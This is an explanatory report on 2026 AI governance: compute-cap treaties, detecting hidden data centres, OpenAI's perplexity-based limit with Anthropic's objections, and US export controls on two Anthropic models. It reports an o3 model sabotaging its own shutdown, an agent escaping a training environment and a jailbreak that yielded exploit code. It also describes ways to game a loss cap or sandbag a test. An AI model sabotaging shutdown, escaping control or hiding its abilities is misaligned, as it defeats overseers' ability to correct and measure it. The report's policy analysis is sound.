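The draft covers the use of finished models in less detail. Scher and colleagues judged that the models of August 2025 could not do enough AI research to matter, so inspectors would only have to distinguish training from other work. They warned that controls would have to become more intrusive once models could automate much of that research. Their judgment is much harder to defend for the models of late 2026.

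A technical body would run the inspections under an Executive Council whose first members would be the United States and China. Any country could request a challenge inspection of a suspected site, and the host would have to grant access within 24 hours of the council's approval. Each country would face at most 20 such inspections a year. But the council would decide by consensus, so either country could veto an inspection of its own territory.

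An earlier version avoided this problem by giving the decision to a majority of a 15-member council with no vetoes. That version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, is on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Scher and colleagues say the newer design reflects the power of the two countries whose participation matters most. The newer design probably makes the treaty easier for them to sign, but if one refuses an inspection, the other has to rely on its own intelligence agencies and on what it can infer from the refusal.

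Penalties start with extra monitoring and sanctions. If these fail, the draft permits "Protective Actions", which include sabotaging computers, seizing chips and bombing data centres. Countries outside the treaty could also be targets. Members agree not to treat proportionate Protective Actions as aggression. A member that wants to leave must give a year's notice and, before leaving, give up or disable its large clusters and chipmaking equipment.

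Scher and colleagues concede that the treaty would mean giving up useful AI, ending the American lead, exposing some secrets and imposing costs on industry and financial markets. It would also give governments powers they could abuse, such as tracking researchers. Scher and colleagues think a race to superintelligence carries a greater risk of tyranny, because whoever controlled the first such system might gain unrivalled power. They also acknowledge that governments do not yet have the political will to sign.

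### Where other proposals draw the line

Three other proposals from 2025 would cap training: *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* by Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, and Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*. *How to Catch a GPU* compares their thresholds with those of the MIRI draft. Two of the proposals also limit processing speed, and the table converts those limits into the equivalent number of H100s running at full speed.

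| Proposal | Training banned above | Training licensed or monitored above | Speed banned above | Speed licensed or monitored above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP | No limit | 16 H100s |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | No threshold | No limit | No threshold |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10,000 H100s | 100 H100s |
| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 100,000 H100s | 1,000 H100s |

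The proposed limits on training range from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. The largest runs of 2025 probably used several times 10^26 FLOP, so the highest limit would have allowed them all, while the lowest would have banned many smaller ones too. Colossus 2 in Memphis, the data centre with the most computing power on Epoch AI's list, has the equivalent of 1.1 million H100s, 11 times Aguirre's upper limit on computing speed.

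### Chips that nobody declared

Inspectors can monitor only the chips they know about, which weakens all four caps. *How to Catch a GPU* (July 2026), by Raymond Koopmanschap and Otto Barten of the Existential Risk Observatory, divides enforcement into three problems. Inspectors must prevent violations on monitored chips, make sure that new chips go to monitored sites, and find existing chips that are elsewhere.

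Koopmanschap and Barten consider the first two problems manageable. If inspectors cannot tell what a monitored site is doing, they can have its power cut off. If they cannot track new chips, governments can halt production at the few factories that make them. Finding hidden chips is harder, and it gets harder still as the compute limit falls, because a small site looks like many ordinary buildings.

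Koopmanschap and Barten start from Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of these to the companies that own them. It attributed another 1.12 million to China without naming an owner, and 3.36 million to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect investigators could trace much of this remainder too, which would leave around a million chips unaccounted for. They treat that as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

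The limit is weaker than it seems, because knowing who owns a chip doesn't reveal where it is. Epoch AI has traced just 15% of the chips, or about 3 million, to specific buildings, although it looked only for large sites. A government could order a well-known company to move some of its chips to a secret site, and those chips would still count among the 15.7 million. The limit of one million therefore applies better to smugglers than to states.

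### What satellites can see

Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* explains that large data centres are visible from above mainly because of their cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts, nearly all of which becomes heat. Its chips fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres, and a row of large cooling towers would look odd beside a building that small. In the United States, only 3% of commercial buildings below 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower.

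At a tenth of that size, a data centre can use the same type of chillers as a hospital or supermarket. A site with 100 H100-equivalents fits in a 12-metre shipping container, with outdoor cooling units like those on many shops and offices.

The evidence for a 10-megawatt detection limit comes from a program by Joshua Clymer that looks for data centres in satellite images. In its test sample, the program found every site above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones, the largest of which drew 3.2 megawatts. Four misses are too few to show exactly where detection fails.

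More compute also fits under this limit as chips become more efficient. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (2026) estimates that an H100 server uses about 1.28 kilowatts per chip, so 10 megawatts could run about 7,800 H100s. On Epoch AI's figures, Colossus 2 needs only 0.85 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, and at that rate 10 megawatts would support nearly 12,000. This is one reason the MIRI draft bans research into more efficient chips.

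Electricity records can also help reveal undeclared data centres, which draw a steady load day and night. But so do smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines, of which the United States has at least 137. Scher and colleagues would send inspectors to every aluminium smelter to check that nobody had converted it into a data centre. An operator could also avoid the records by generating its own power, though a power plant is hard to hide.

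Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably locate data centres as small as about 10,000 H100-equivalents. Koopmanschap and Barten broadly agree about sites that nobody is trying to hide. They conclude that if a state does try to hide sites, inspectors cannot rule out hidden ones of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although hiding 100,000 would be difficult.

That conclusion is cautious and rests on limited evidence. Koopmanschap and Barten say that the 10,000 figure comes from a single analysis of public data, and that their study of deliberate concealment leaves large uncertainties. Intelligence agencies may be able to find much smaller sites. However, the study doesn't cover legal and commercial obstacles, how the United States and China would check each other's searches, or whether anyone would respond once inspectors found a violation.

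### How long a hidden site would need

The table shows how long hidden sites of different sizes would take to complete a training run if each H100-equivalent runs at 40% of full speed.

| Hidden H100-equivalents | 10^24 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 29 days | 289 days | 79 years |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 29 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 289 days |

On the faster assumptions in the MIRI draft, all these times would be about 60% shorter.

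A hidden site of 10,000 H100-equivalents could break the MIRI cap in three days. The draft's dispute procedure gives a suspected country five days to explain itself and, once the council has called for an inspection, another 24 hours to admit inspectors, so the run could be over before they arrived.

Scher and colleagues deliberately set the cap below the level they consider dangerous, which gives inspectors extra time to find the same site after it passes the cap. If the danger began at 10^26 FLOP, the site would need 289 days to reach that level. If it began at 10^25 FLOP, because methods had improved or the estimate was wrong, the site would need about a month.

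Inspectors could enforce a cap of 10^27 FLOP much more easily than a lower one, since a site of 10,000 H100-equivalents would need eight years to exceed it. But the higher cap would also let developers legally build much more powerful models. A government choosing between the two caps has to decide whether it is more worried about hidden sites or about those legal models.

The risk from hidden chips also changes over time. If inspectors tracked every new chip, a secret site could not replace the ones that failed. If 10% failed each year, the site would lose half its computing power in about six and a half years, though research by its staff might make the remaining chips more useful. The risk from declared chips can grow during a pause. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) argues that if countries keep adding chips, a state that breaks the agreement can catch up with the most advanced models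 sooner, so its rival has less time to respond. The MIRI draft lets the council limit chip production for this reason, but does not require it to.

### Under the sea or in sixteen garages

*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) examines the suggestion that a state could hide 100,000 H100s by sinking them in sealed capsules off the coast. Microsoft kept 864 servers on the seabed off Orkney for two years, and they failed at about an eighth of the rate of similar servers on land.

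Powering and cooling an underwater data center would be feasible. A submarine cable can carry the 150 to 200 megawatts required, and the surrounding water would absorb enough of the heat that satellites would probably not detect it. Maintenance would be the main difficulty. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, the run stopped unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days. At the same rate per chip, a cluster of 100,000 would stop about every half hour. Some of these faults require a person to unplug and clean a cable, which nobody can do inside a sealed capsule, so the operator would need to install many spare parts and connections in advance.

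Building an underwater data center would also be conspicuous. Teague and colleagues estimate that only 14 to 17 countries can build full-sized submarines, which need similar pressure hulls, and that the world has about 60 cable-laying ships, all of which carry tracking transponders. They conclude that a state would more likely hide its chips underground or in a disguised industrial building.

A cheat could also split training across small sites. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) calculates that 16 clusters of 16 H100s, joined by ordinary connections of one gigabit a second, could do the equivalent of a 10^25 FLOP run for about $12.9 million. Each cluster would be just small enough to escape registration. Under the MIRI draft's assumptions about speed, the 256 chips would pass 10^24 FLOP in under seven weeks and 10^25 in about 15 months, plus the time lost waiting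 for data from one another.

The draft treaty forbids splitting 256 chips among 16 sites if they work together, since it counts them as a single cluster. Such a split would be hard to detect, because each group of 16 chips would draw about 20 kilowatts, far less than a supermarket. Sales records and informants are more promising than satellites, because someone has to buy 256 expensive chips and install them in 16 places.

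However, a network of small clusters is a poor way to train the largest models. Those 256 chips would need more than a century to complete a run of 10^27 FLOP. The 16-chip limit is therefore weakest against runs only slightly above the MIRI cap. A cheat would need thousands of clusters or one big site for a much larger run.

### An inspectorate that does not wait for an accusation

A treaty needs inspectors to find hidden chips. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, a June 2026 Alva Myrdal Centre post by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, examines 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties signed between 1959 and 2015. In treaties between two countries, the parties inspected each other in 95% of cases. In treaties with more members, an international organisation supplied the inspectors in 47% of cases, and such organisations used remote monitoring eight to nine times as often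 as states inspecting each other.

Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose a new organisation for AI with three layers. The first is a worldwide monitoring network that collects data on electricity grids, chip exports and cloud use, and any data companies volunteer. The second is on-site inspections, which follow an anomaly in the data or a request from a member, with routine visits to the largest sites. The third is a right to challenge inspections that the monitoring data would trigger automatically.

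Under past treaties, members have seldom demanded a challenge inspection when the suspect had a powerful ally, and nobody had demanded one under the Chemical Weapons Convention by 2018. With the automatic trigger, unusual power use alone would prompt an inspection, so no government would have to make an accusation. The trigger could also remove the veto in the MIRI draft that lets the United States or China block an inspection of its own territory.

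How well this works depends on the number of false alarms. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide that draw more than 10 megawatts. If one in a hundred set off a false alarm each year, inspectors would make 3 to 13 unnecessary visits. The IAEA already carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year, so a new body could easily handle that many. But the United States alone has millions of commercial customers with loads of around 100 kilowatts, and the same rate of false alarms among them would mean tens of thousands of visits a year. Automatic triggers therefore suit the search for large sites, where satellites are also most useful.

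The suspected government could also falsify the data, since much of it would come from power companies and customs offices that it may control. Inspectors would therefore need their own measurements as well. The post does not specify how large an anomaly should be to trigger a visit.

Andersson Sundén and colleagues also point out where older treaties offer little guidance. Sarin has no civilian use, so chemical inspectors can test for it, while an AI inspector may have to judge whether a capability is dangerous. The 1997 rules for chemical inspections still largely work, but AI changes every 6 to 24 months. Staffing may be just as difficult, because international inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while leading AI companies may pay senior engineers $500,000 to $3 million.

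### The case against a treaty

Some critics think better inspections would not help. Michaela Dodge is a researcher at the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, and Michael Hochberg is a physicist who has founded several semiconductor companies. Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake* that arms control works by counting and capping weapons, while AI is a general-purpose technology that depends on a country's whole industrial base. The same model can draft a legal brief or a fraudulent email, and the equipment would look the same to an inspector. They say that chips, weights, engineers and electricity do not lend themselves to inspections or ceilings.

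They also expect China to cheat. They argue that American companies would obey a treaty because courts would enforce it, while the Chinese Communist Party would ensure that its own members did not. They compare this with Germany's violations of the Versailles Treaty and Soviet conduct during the Cold War. Even a treaty that both sides obeyed would help China, they say, because it is behind in both models and chips and would gain from slowing the leader. They want the United States to deny China and its partners chips, chipmaking tools, cloud access and expertise, and to develop its own AI as fast as possible.

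The MIRI draft predates this article, but its commentary discusses many of the same issues. The draft caps all large training runs regardless of purpose, so inspectors would only have to count chips and computation. The point about legal briefs and fraudulent emails therefore does little to weaken the draft.

The policy Dodge and Hochberg propose also depends on counting chips. It would control access to hardware, including chips that are already abroad, and they cite smuggling as evidence that such controls leak badly. If the United States cannot track chips well enough for a treaty, its export controls will suffer as well. But a treaty would require tighter tracking, because export controls still slow China down if a tenth of the chips get through, while a single hidden site could defeat a ban on large training runs.

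Scher and colleagues partly agree with their critics about cheating. They assume that neither country will trust the other, so each would keep its own intelligence effort and receive everything the inspectors learned. They also think that a country has less to gain by cheating than in earlier arms races, since a superintelligence that nobody can control would kill its builders along with everyone else. But that prospect can deter only a government that believes in it. Dodge and Hochberg take the loss of control seriously enough to cite an experiment in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged its own shutdown in 79 of 100 runs, and in 7 of 100 even when told to allow the shutdown. They still recommend going as quickly as possible, and do not explain how the winner of the race would keep control of its systems.

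Scher and colleagues accept that the treaty would end the American lead, but they estimate that the lead is small and that the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months if the United States paused alone. A joint halt might preserve part of the lead for a while, because American companies could keep running their stronger existing models and Chinese companies could not legally train models as strong. The United States would lose more from the limits on chips, because its advantage there is larger and would otherwise let it keep building better models.

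Evidence could settle some of these questions. Researchers can measure how far Chinese models trail American ones, and China's output of advanced chips will show whether foreign suppliers stay dominant for the five to ten years that Dodge and Hochberg expect under good policies. It is much harder to know in advance whether Beijing would honour a treaty. Chinese companies' smuggling is weak evidence, since they are evading American rules that their government never accepted. No experiment could safely test whether a superintelligence would escape control.

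The dispute about hidden chips would be easier to test. One team could put 10 megawatts of electric heaters in a disguised factory, since heaters draw power and give off heat as chips do. A second team would then search for the factory using satellite images and grid records, without knowing which region it was in.

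## The November 2026 proposal to limit AI by measured capability

Governments mostly worry about what a model can do, which a cap on training compute limits only indirectly. A limit on measured capability would hold up better as training methods improve, if rivals could agree on what to measure.

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed limiting AI by measured capability in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want AI laboratories to agree on how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people's own abilities grow. A laboratory would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. Altman and Brockman suggest perplexity, a score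 for how well a model predicts text, as a shared measure. They say the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, but they don't give a figure for it or say who would check compliance or what the penalty for a violation would be.

OpenAI's leaders used to be more doubtful. In 2023 Altman, Brockman and Sutskever wrote in *Governance of superintelligence* that stopping its creation would take "something like a global surveillance regime", and that even this might fail. In September 2026, after an AI agent escaped from a closed training environment, OpenAI alone paused training and testing of its strongest models, and it says it fell behind competitors as a result. Companies face the same arms-race problem as states, since restraint puts whoever tries it first at a disadvantage.

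### How perplexity works

A language model gives a probability to every possible next token, meaning a word or word fragment. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the test with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The tester shows the model the first three words and looks up the probability it gave to "chocolate". After doing this for every token in a text, the tester averages the negative logarithms:

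loss = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) ÷ *n*

perplexity = *e*^loss

Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.8 and 0.1 to the four tokens of a short text. Its loss is 1.15 and its perplexity is 3.2, which is about the uncertainty of a choice among three equally likely options. A perfect predictor would have a loss of 0 and a perplexity of 1.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), had already argued for this measure on 22 November in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. He published the losses of OpenAI's models, which he acknowledged would give competitors a clearer picture of the company's position. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics.

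A loss of 0.99 means a perplexity of 2.69, and a loss of 0.76 means 2.14. On a typical token, the older model gives the correct token a probability of 37% and the newer one 47%. This difference compounds with length, so over a passage of 100 tokens, the newer model gives the true text about ten billion times the probability that the older one does.

Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at losses between 0.68 and 0.70, though the loss does not indicate which abilities those will be. Altman and Brockman want to limit how far a model exceeds human ability. Loss cannot measure this either, because models already predict text better than people do.

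### Why the test text has to stay secret

Some texts are easier to predict than others, so two models' scores are comparable only if both are tested on the same text. A model trained on that text could memorize it, which would lower its loss without making it more capable. OpenAI tests on part of its own internal code, which it keeps out of training. Its staff, quoted in *GPT 4.5*, called this code "a very good held out" because they knew it was not on the internet.

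Developers normally want good scores, but under a limit, a company close to the cap would be tempted to make its model look weaker than it is. If the company knew the test text, it could train the model to do badly on that text and well on everything else.

Testing on private texts also makes laboratories' results hard to compare. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) points out that OpenAI and Anthropic each measure loss on their own code, so a loss of 0.76 at one can't be compared with a figure from the other. Developers also divide text into tokens differently. A total loss of 1,000 on a passage averages 1.0 per token if the passage is split into 1,000 tokens and 1.11 if it is split into 900, even though the prediction is equally good. Dividing by the number of characters instead would remove this difference. Larsen, Lifland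 and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think a third party could easily build a shared test set.

### Faster progress in 2026

OpenAI's record covers 13 models. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the research group METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, or seven times faster. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take 2.7 years at the old rate but less than five months at the new one. The new rate would leave little time to negotiate a limit and develop the safeguards for passing it.

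The new rate may not last. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, that OpenAI had failed to scale up this stage of training for two years and then applied two years of research at once, which would make the drop partly a one-off. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) reports a suspicion that the curve's shape is a measurement artefact, and notes that OpenAI admits its test set is small.

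Two broader indices of capability show no such break in trend. METR researchers have tentatively suggested that loss and the indices disagree because models differ in how well they use longer outputs, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report. Negotiators who relied on loss rather than the indices would think 2026 was an exceptional year.

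### What better methods do to a FLOP threshold

Suppose the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor *g* each year. An ability that takes *C* FLOP now will then take

*C* ÷ *g*^*t*

after *t* years. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the requirement had halved about every eight months since 2012, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. Halving every eight months makes *g* about 2.8, so a model that needs 10^26 FLOP today would need only 10^25 in 27 months. Across Epoch AI's range, this takes between 17 months and nearly four years. A treaty with a fixed cap of 10^25 would ban the model at first and permit it later, without anyone amending a word.

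Single companies can move much faster. The AI developer Magic announced in September 2026 that it had matched DeepSeek V4 Pro Base, an open-weight model, with about a fiftieth of the compute. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) puts the cost at about $0.5 million and the compute at around half of GPT-3's, or roughly 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP. The MIRI draft's cap of 10^24 FLOP would therefore have banned DeepSeek's run but allowed Magic's, subject to approval. Sixteen H100s, which the draft lets anyone keep unregistered, could repeat Magic's run in under ten months at 40% of full speed.

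Thresholds aimed at the most advanced models have the same weakness. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed in December that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP each, and many took far less. These included models that advanced the frontier, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report by 机器之心. A regulator who set a 10^26 threshold based on the largest runs of 2025 would have missed most of the 2026 Claude models.

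Governments could lower the cap every year to keep up, but they would need to know *g*, and there may be no single value. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many new methods help large runs more than small ones. In his hypothetical example, one method makes a run of 10^20 FLOP 1.1 times as efficient and a run of 10^25 FLOP four times as efficient. This is somewhat reassuring for inspectors, because such methods would help a small hidden cluster less than a large declared one.

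A limit on loss does not need adjusting as training methods improve. Loss falls when a developer buys more chips or finds a better method, so the cap would stop pretrained models at the same quality either way.

### Anthropic's objections

Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan welcomed the idea of shared measures and published Anthropic's loss curve, but listed three drawbacks of using loss as a limit.

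Pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, is only the first stage of training, so pretraining loss does not reflect what the model gains from reinforcement learning afterwards. Kaplan compared the losses of OpenAI's models with their scores on Anthropic's internal index of overall capability.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
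| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | Roughly the same as GPT-4o | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | Lower than o3 | 137 |

Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of the gap between GPT-4o and o3 to reinforcement learning. A cap between the losses of GPT-4.5 and o3 would have banned GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the stronger model. *Don't Worry About the Vase* observes that pretraining hardly improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, so a cap at GPT-4's level would have prevented very little of OpenAI's progress in that time.

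Kaplan also thinks the measure is easy to game. A developer could adjust its training so that the loss looks worse while the model stays as strong, at almost no cost, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026). Larsen and colleagues give the extreme example of a model that never writes the letter Z. It can be extremely capable, but it gives any text containing a Z a probability of zero, which makes its perplexity infinite.

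A developer could also cheat more subtly, and with very little work, by adding a step that moves 6% of every prediction to a nonsense word. Suppose a model has a loss of 0.70 and the rules require at least 0.76. With the added step, each true token gets 94% of its former probability, which raises the loss by 0.06, and the model passes. The developer can then delete the step to restore the original model. Auditors could catch this by reading the code, so Larsen and colleagues want them to inspect training methods and data, and to train the model further to bring out abilities that its developer has hidden. They concede that it may be unclear what counts as gaming when a company changes its training objective for legitimate reasons.

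The third drawback is that companies barred from improving pretraining would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may be more dangerous. Anthropic has evidence that flaws in some of its thousands of reinforcement learning environments contributed to recent incidents. No one has tried a pretraining cap, so this shift is a prediction, and laboratories were already investing heavily in reinforcement learning without one. Larsen and colleagues nevertheless think a developer may be able to turn an existing pretrained model into a superhuman AI researcher through later training alone.

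Pachocki had acknowledged that loss misses advances outside pretraining and is hard to compare across laboratories. He proposed limits based on "perplexity and other measurements", so he and Kaplan disagree less than it seems. Kaplan would also track a finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. These measures are closer to what people fear, but harder to write into an agreement. For example, a model's ability to evade monitoring depends on how good the monitor is.

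### Who runs the test

The proposal comes closer to answering what to count than to answering the other three questions for a verified limit. Loss is an exact number once the parties agree on the text and the unit, even if it is the wrong quantity to limit.

Gathering the evidence is harder, since neither a laboratory nor its government can be the only judge of the laboratory's score. A rival that brought its own secret text would have to run it through the host's unreleased model. Cankaya's sealed room could keep both secret, because the text and the model would go in and only the score would come out. Inspectors would still need to confirm that they were testing the right model, which they could do by comparing the hash of its weights with hashes logged on the chips during training.

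The experience of friendly evaluators suggests how strongly laboratories would resist outside inspection. Anthropic gave METR unusually deep access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which judged how far AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but readers have to take much of the reasoning on trust. Neither Beijing nor Washington would accept findings from the other country's evaluators on those terms.

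A perplexity test cannot detect a model that its owner never submits. Outsiders know about three unreleased Anthropic models from August, September and November 2026, the last of them well ahead of its best public model, only because Anthropic chose to include them in its December chart. Inspectors cannot measure a hidden model's loss from outside, so they would have to look for the training run through chip records, power use and informants. A capability limit therefore still needs a compute threshold, though a much lower one that triggers a test instead of a ban.

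One advantage of loss is that developers measure it throughout pretraining and can forecast it before they start, so an inspector with access to those readings could raise the alarm before a run crossed the limit. But Larsen and colleagues warn that a cap on loss could also make breakout faster, because companies would keep discovering better methods that they were not allowed to use at full scale. A company that left the agreement, or a spy who stole the methods, could then catch up very quickly. Larsen and colleagues still favour the proposal, provided a reasonable third party adjudicates, and would prefer to limit research into pretraining methods too.

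The response to violations is the least developed part of the proposal. Laboratories can shame one another or resume racing, but they cannot impose sanctions. At the India AI Impact Summit in 2026, Altman compared the oversight AI needs to the IAEA's role in nuclear power, according to MIT Sloan ME's *Altman Sees Superintelligence Arriving in a Couple of Years*. Even the IAEA has to refer violations to the Security Council, and the November proposal has no equivalent body to refer them to.

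### Launchers, warheads and throw-weight

American and Soviet negotiators spent almost twenty years arguing about a similar choice. In 1972, SALT I froze the number of missile launchers, which satellites could count. But the United States was already putting several warheads on each missile, and the Soviet Union soon did the same, so both arsenals grew within the launcher limits. American critics wanted to limit throw-weight, the mass a missile can deliver, because the larger Soviet missiles could carry many more warheads.

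In this comparison, compute is like launchers because inspectors can count it but each unit keeps getting more powerful. Pretraining loss is more like throw-weight because it indicates potential. Developers turn that potential into usable ability through later training, much as engineers fill a large missile with warheads.

The nuclear arms negotiators eventually stopped looking for a single unit. START I, signed in 1991, limited missiles and bombers, warheads and throw-weight together. To account for hidden potential, SALT II had already counted every missile of a type that had flown with multiple warheads as carrying them. An AI agreement could similarly assign each pretrained model the highest score achieved by any version built on it. If someone had built a model like o3 from the same base as GPT-4o, that base would receive the higher score despite GPT-4o's low one. The rule would work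 only after someone had built the more capable version.

Missile tests were also hard to hide. Each side tracked the other's flights with radar and recorded the signals that the missiles sent back, which it could do from a ship. START I banned most encryption of those signals. An AI laboratory can test a model without sending anything outside the building, so its rivals would need permission to see the results.

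## The June 2026 export controls on two Anthropic models

Limits on compute and on measured ability apply while a developer is building a model. A government can also try to control who gets the finished model, as the United States did in June 2026 with a model already on sale. Although it acted alone and against one American company, which isn't arms control, rivals trying to agree on sharing models would face the same questions that divided Anthropic and the Commerce Department, including what counts as sharing and what evidence justifies stopping it.

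### From release to recall

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. The two share one underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic made Fable 5 available to the public, with strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, which lets selected organisations use Anthropic's strongest models to find and repair software flaws.

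Researchers at Amazon then found a way to get around Fable 5's safeguards, known as a "jailbreak". They prompted it to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Amazon's report reached the government. At 1 p.m. on Friday 12 June, officials told Anthropic to take both models down within 90 minutes and gave no details of the threat, according to a company source in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). An official told Axios that the administration had already spent hours that day asking the company to withdraw Fable.

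At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. The letter required a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could use either model inside or outside the United States. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. Users had lost access to Fable by about 10 p.m.

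Officials gave several reasons for the controls. In the letter, Lutnick cited a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would get the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model. A person familiar with the matter also cited a suspicion that a China-linked group had already used Mythos, according to Albergotti's *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (2026). Anthropic said the White House had not raised this suspicion in their conversations about the jailbreak and the controls.

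Anthropic called the jailbreak narrow and the flaws minor. It later reported that every model it tested could write the same exploit, including its own older Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Anthropic had an obvious interest in these findings, and its comparison covers only what Amazon reported, so the technique might have unlocked other abilities. A source close to the company denied that Anthropic had refused to fix anything, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026). Administration officials told Fox Business that the workaround gave access to the stronger model's full cyber abilities, but they published no evidence.

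Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told Congress in July that the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks, according to S&P Global (2026). He said the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a testing body within the Commerce Department, was responsible for such assessments. But Anthropic reports that the center's researchers tested both the original and new safeguards on Fable and found both sets extraordinarily strong. If both accounts are right, the jailbreak alone hardly explains a worldwide ban. Distrust probably contributed, since a senior official blamed the controls on Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to the warning. The company had also been fighting the Pentagon since early 2026 over military uses of its models, although Sacks denied any connection.

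### The terms for lifting the controls

On 26 June, Lutnick let named organisations and their foreign employees use Mythos 5 without a licence, as Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* reports. On 30 June he lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 became available again the next day.

According to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), Anthropic committed in return to look for security risks and address them, work with the government on standards for releasing current and future models, and report malicious activity. Anthropic also trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers. It blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases, but it also blocks more harmless coding requests than before. Anthropic promised government testers early access to future models that advance abilities relevant to national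 security, along with help from its staff and some of its computing power.

Lutnick reserved the right to bring back the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Spencer Fane points out that he set no criteria for this and offered no notice, hearing or appeal. In September, Lutnick said that the administration trusted Anthropic because "They've done what we asked", according to Axios' *Lutnick* (2026). The controls got Anthropic to cooperate, but another government could not tell from these terms when it might lose access.

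### Weights, answers or access

Brian Egan, a former legal adviser to the US State Department, analysed the order before its text became public. In *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, published by Just Security, he inferred that it rested on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, under which Commerce can privately tell a company that it needs a licence. Commerce had often used such letters to stop chip sales to particular Chinese buyers. Egan considered the method familiar, but he thought the letter's breadth was unprecedented because it covered every foreign national in the world. He treated the order as a restriction on access and did not separately examine whether it covered the weights.

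Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June. Lutnick had used the Act, as Egan expected, citing powers under it to control exports that might reach military intelligence users in certain countries and to impose interim controls on emerging technology. The letter required a licence both for sending the models abroad and for "release of the model" to a foreign national, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*. On that wording, the order covered both the models' weights and access to the models.

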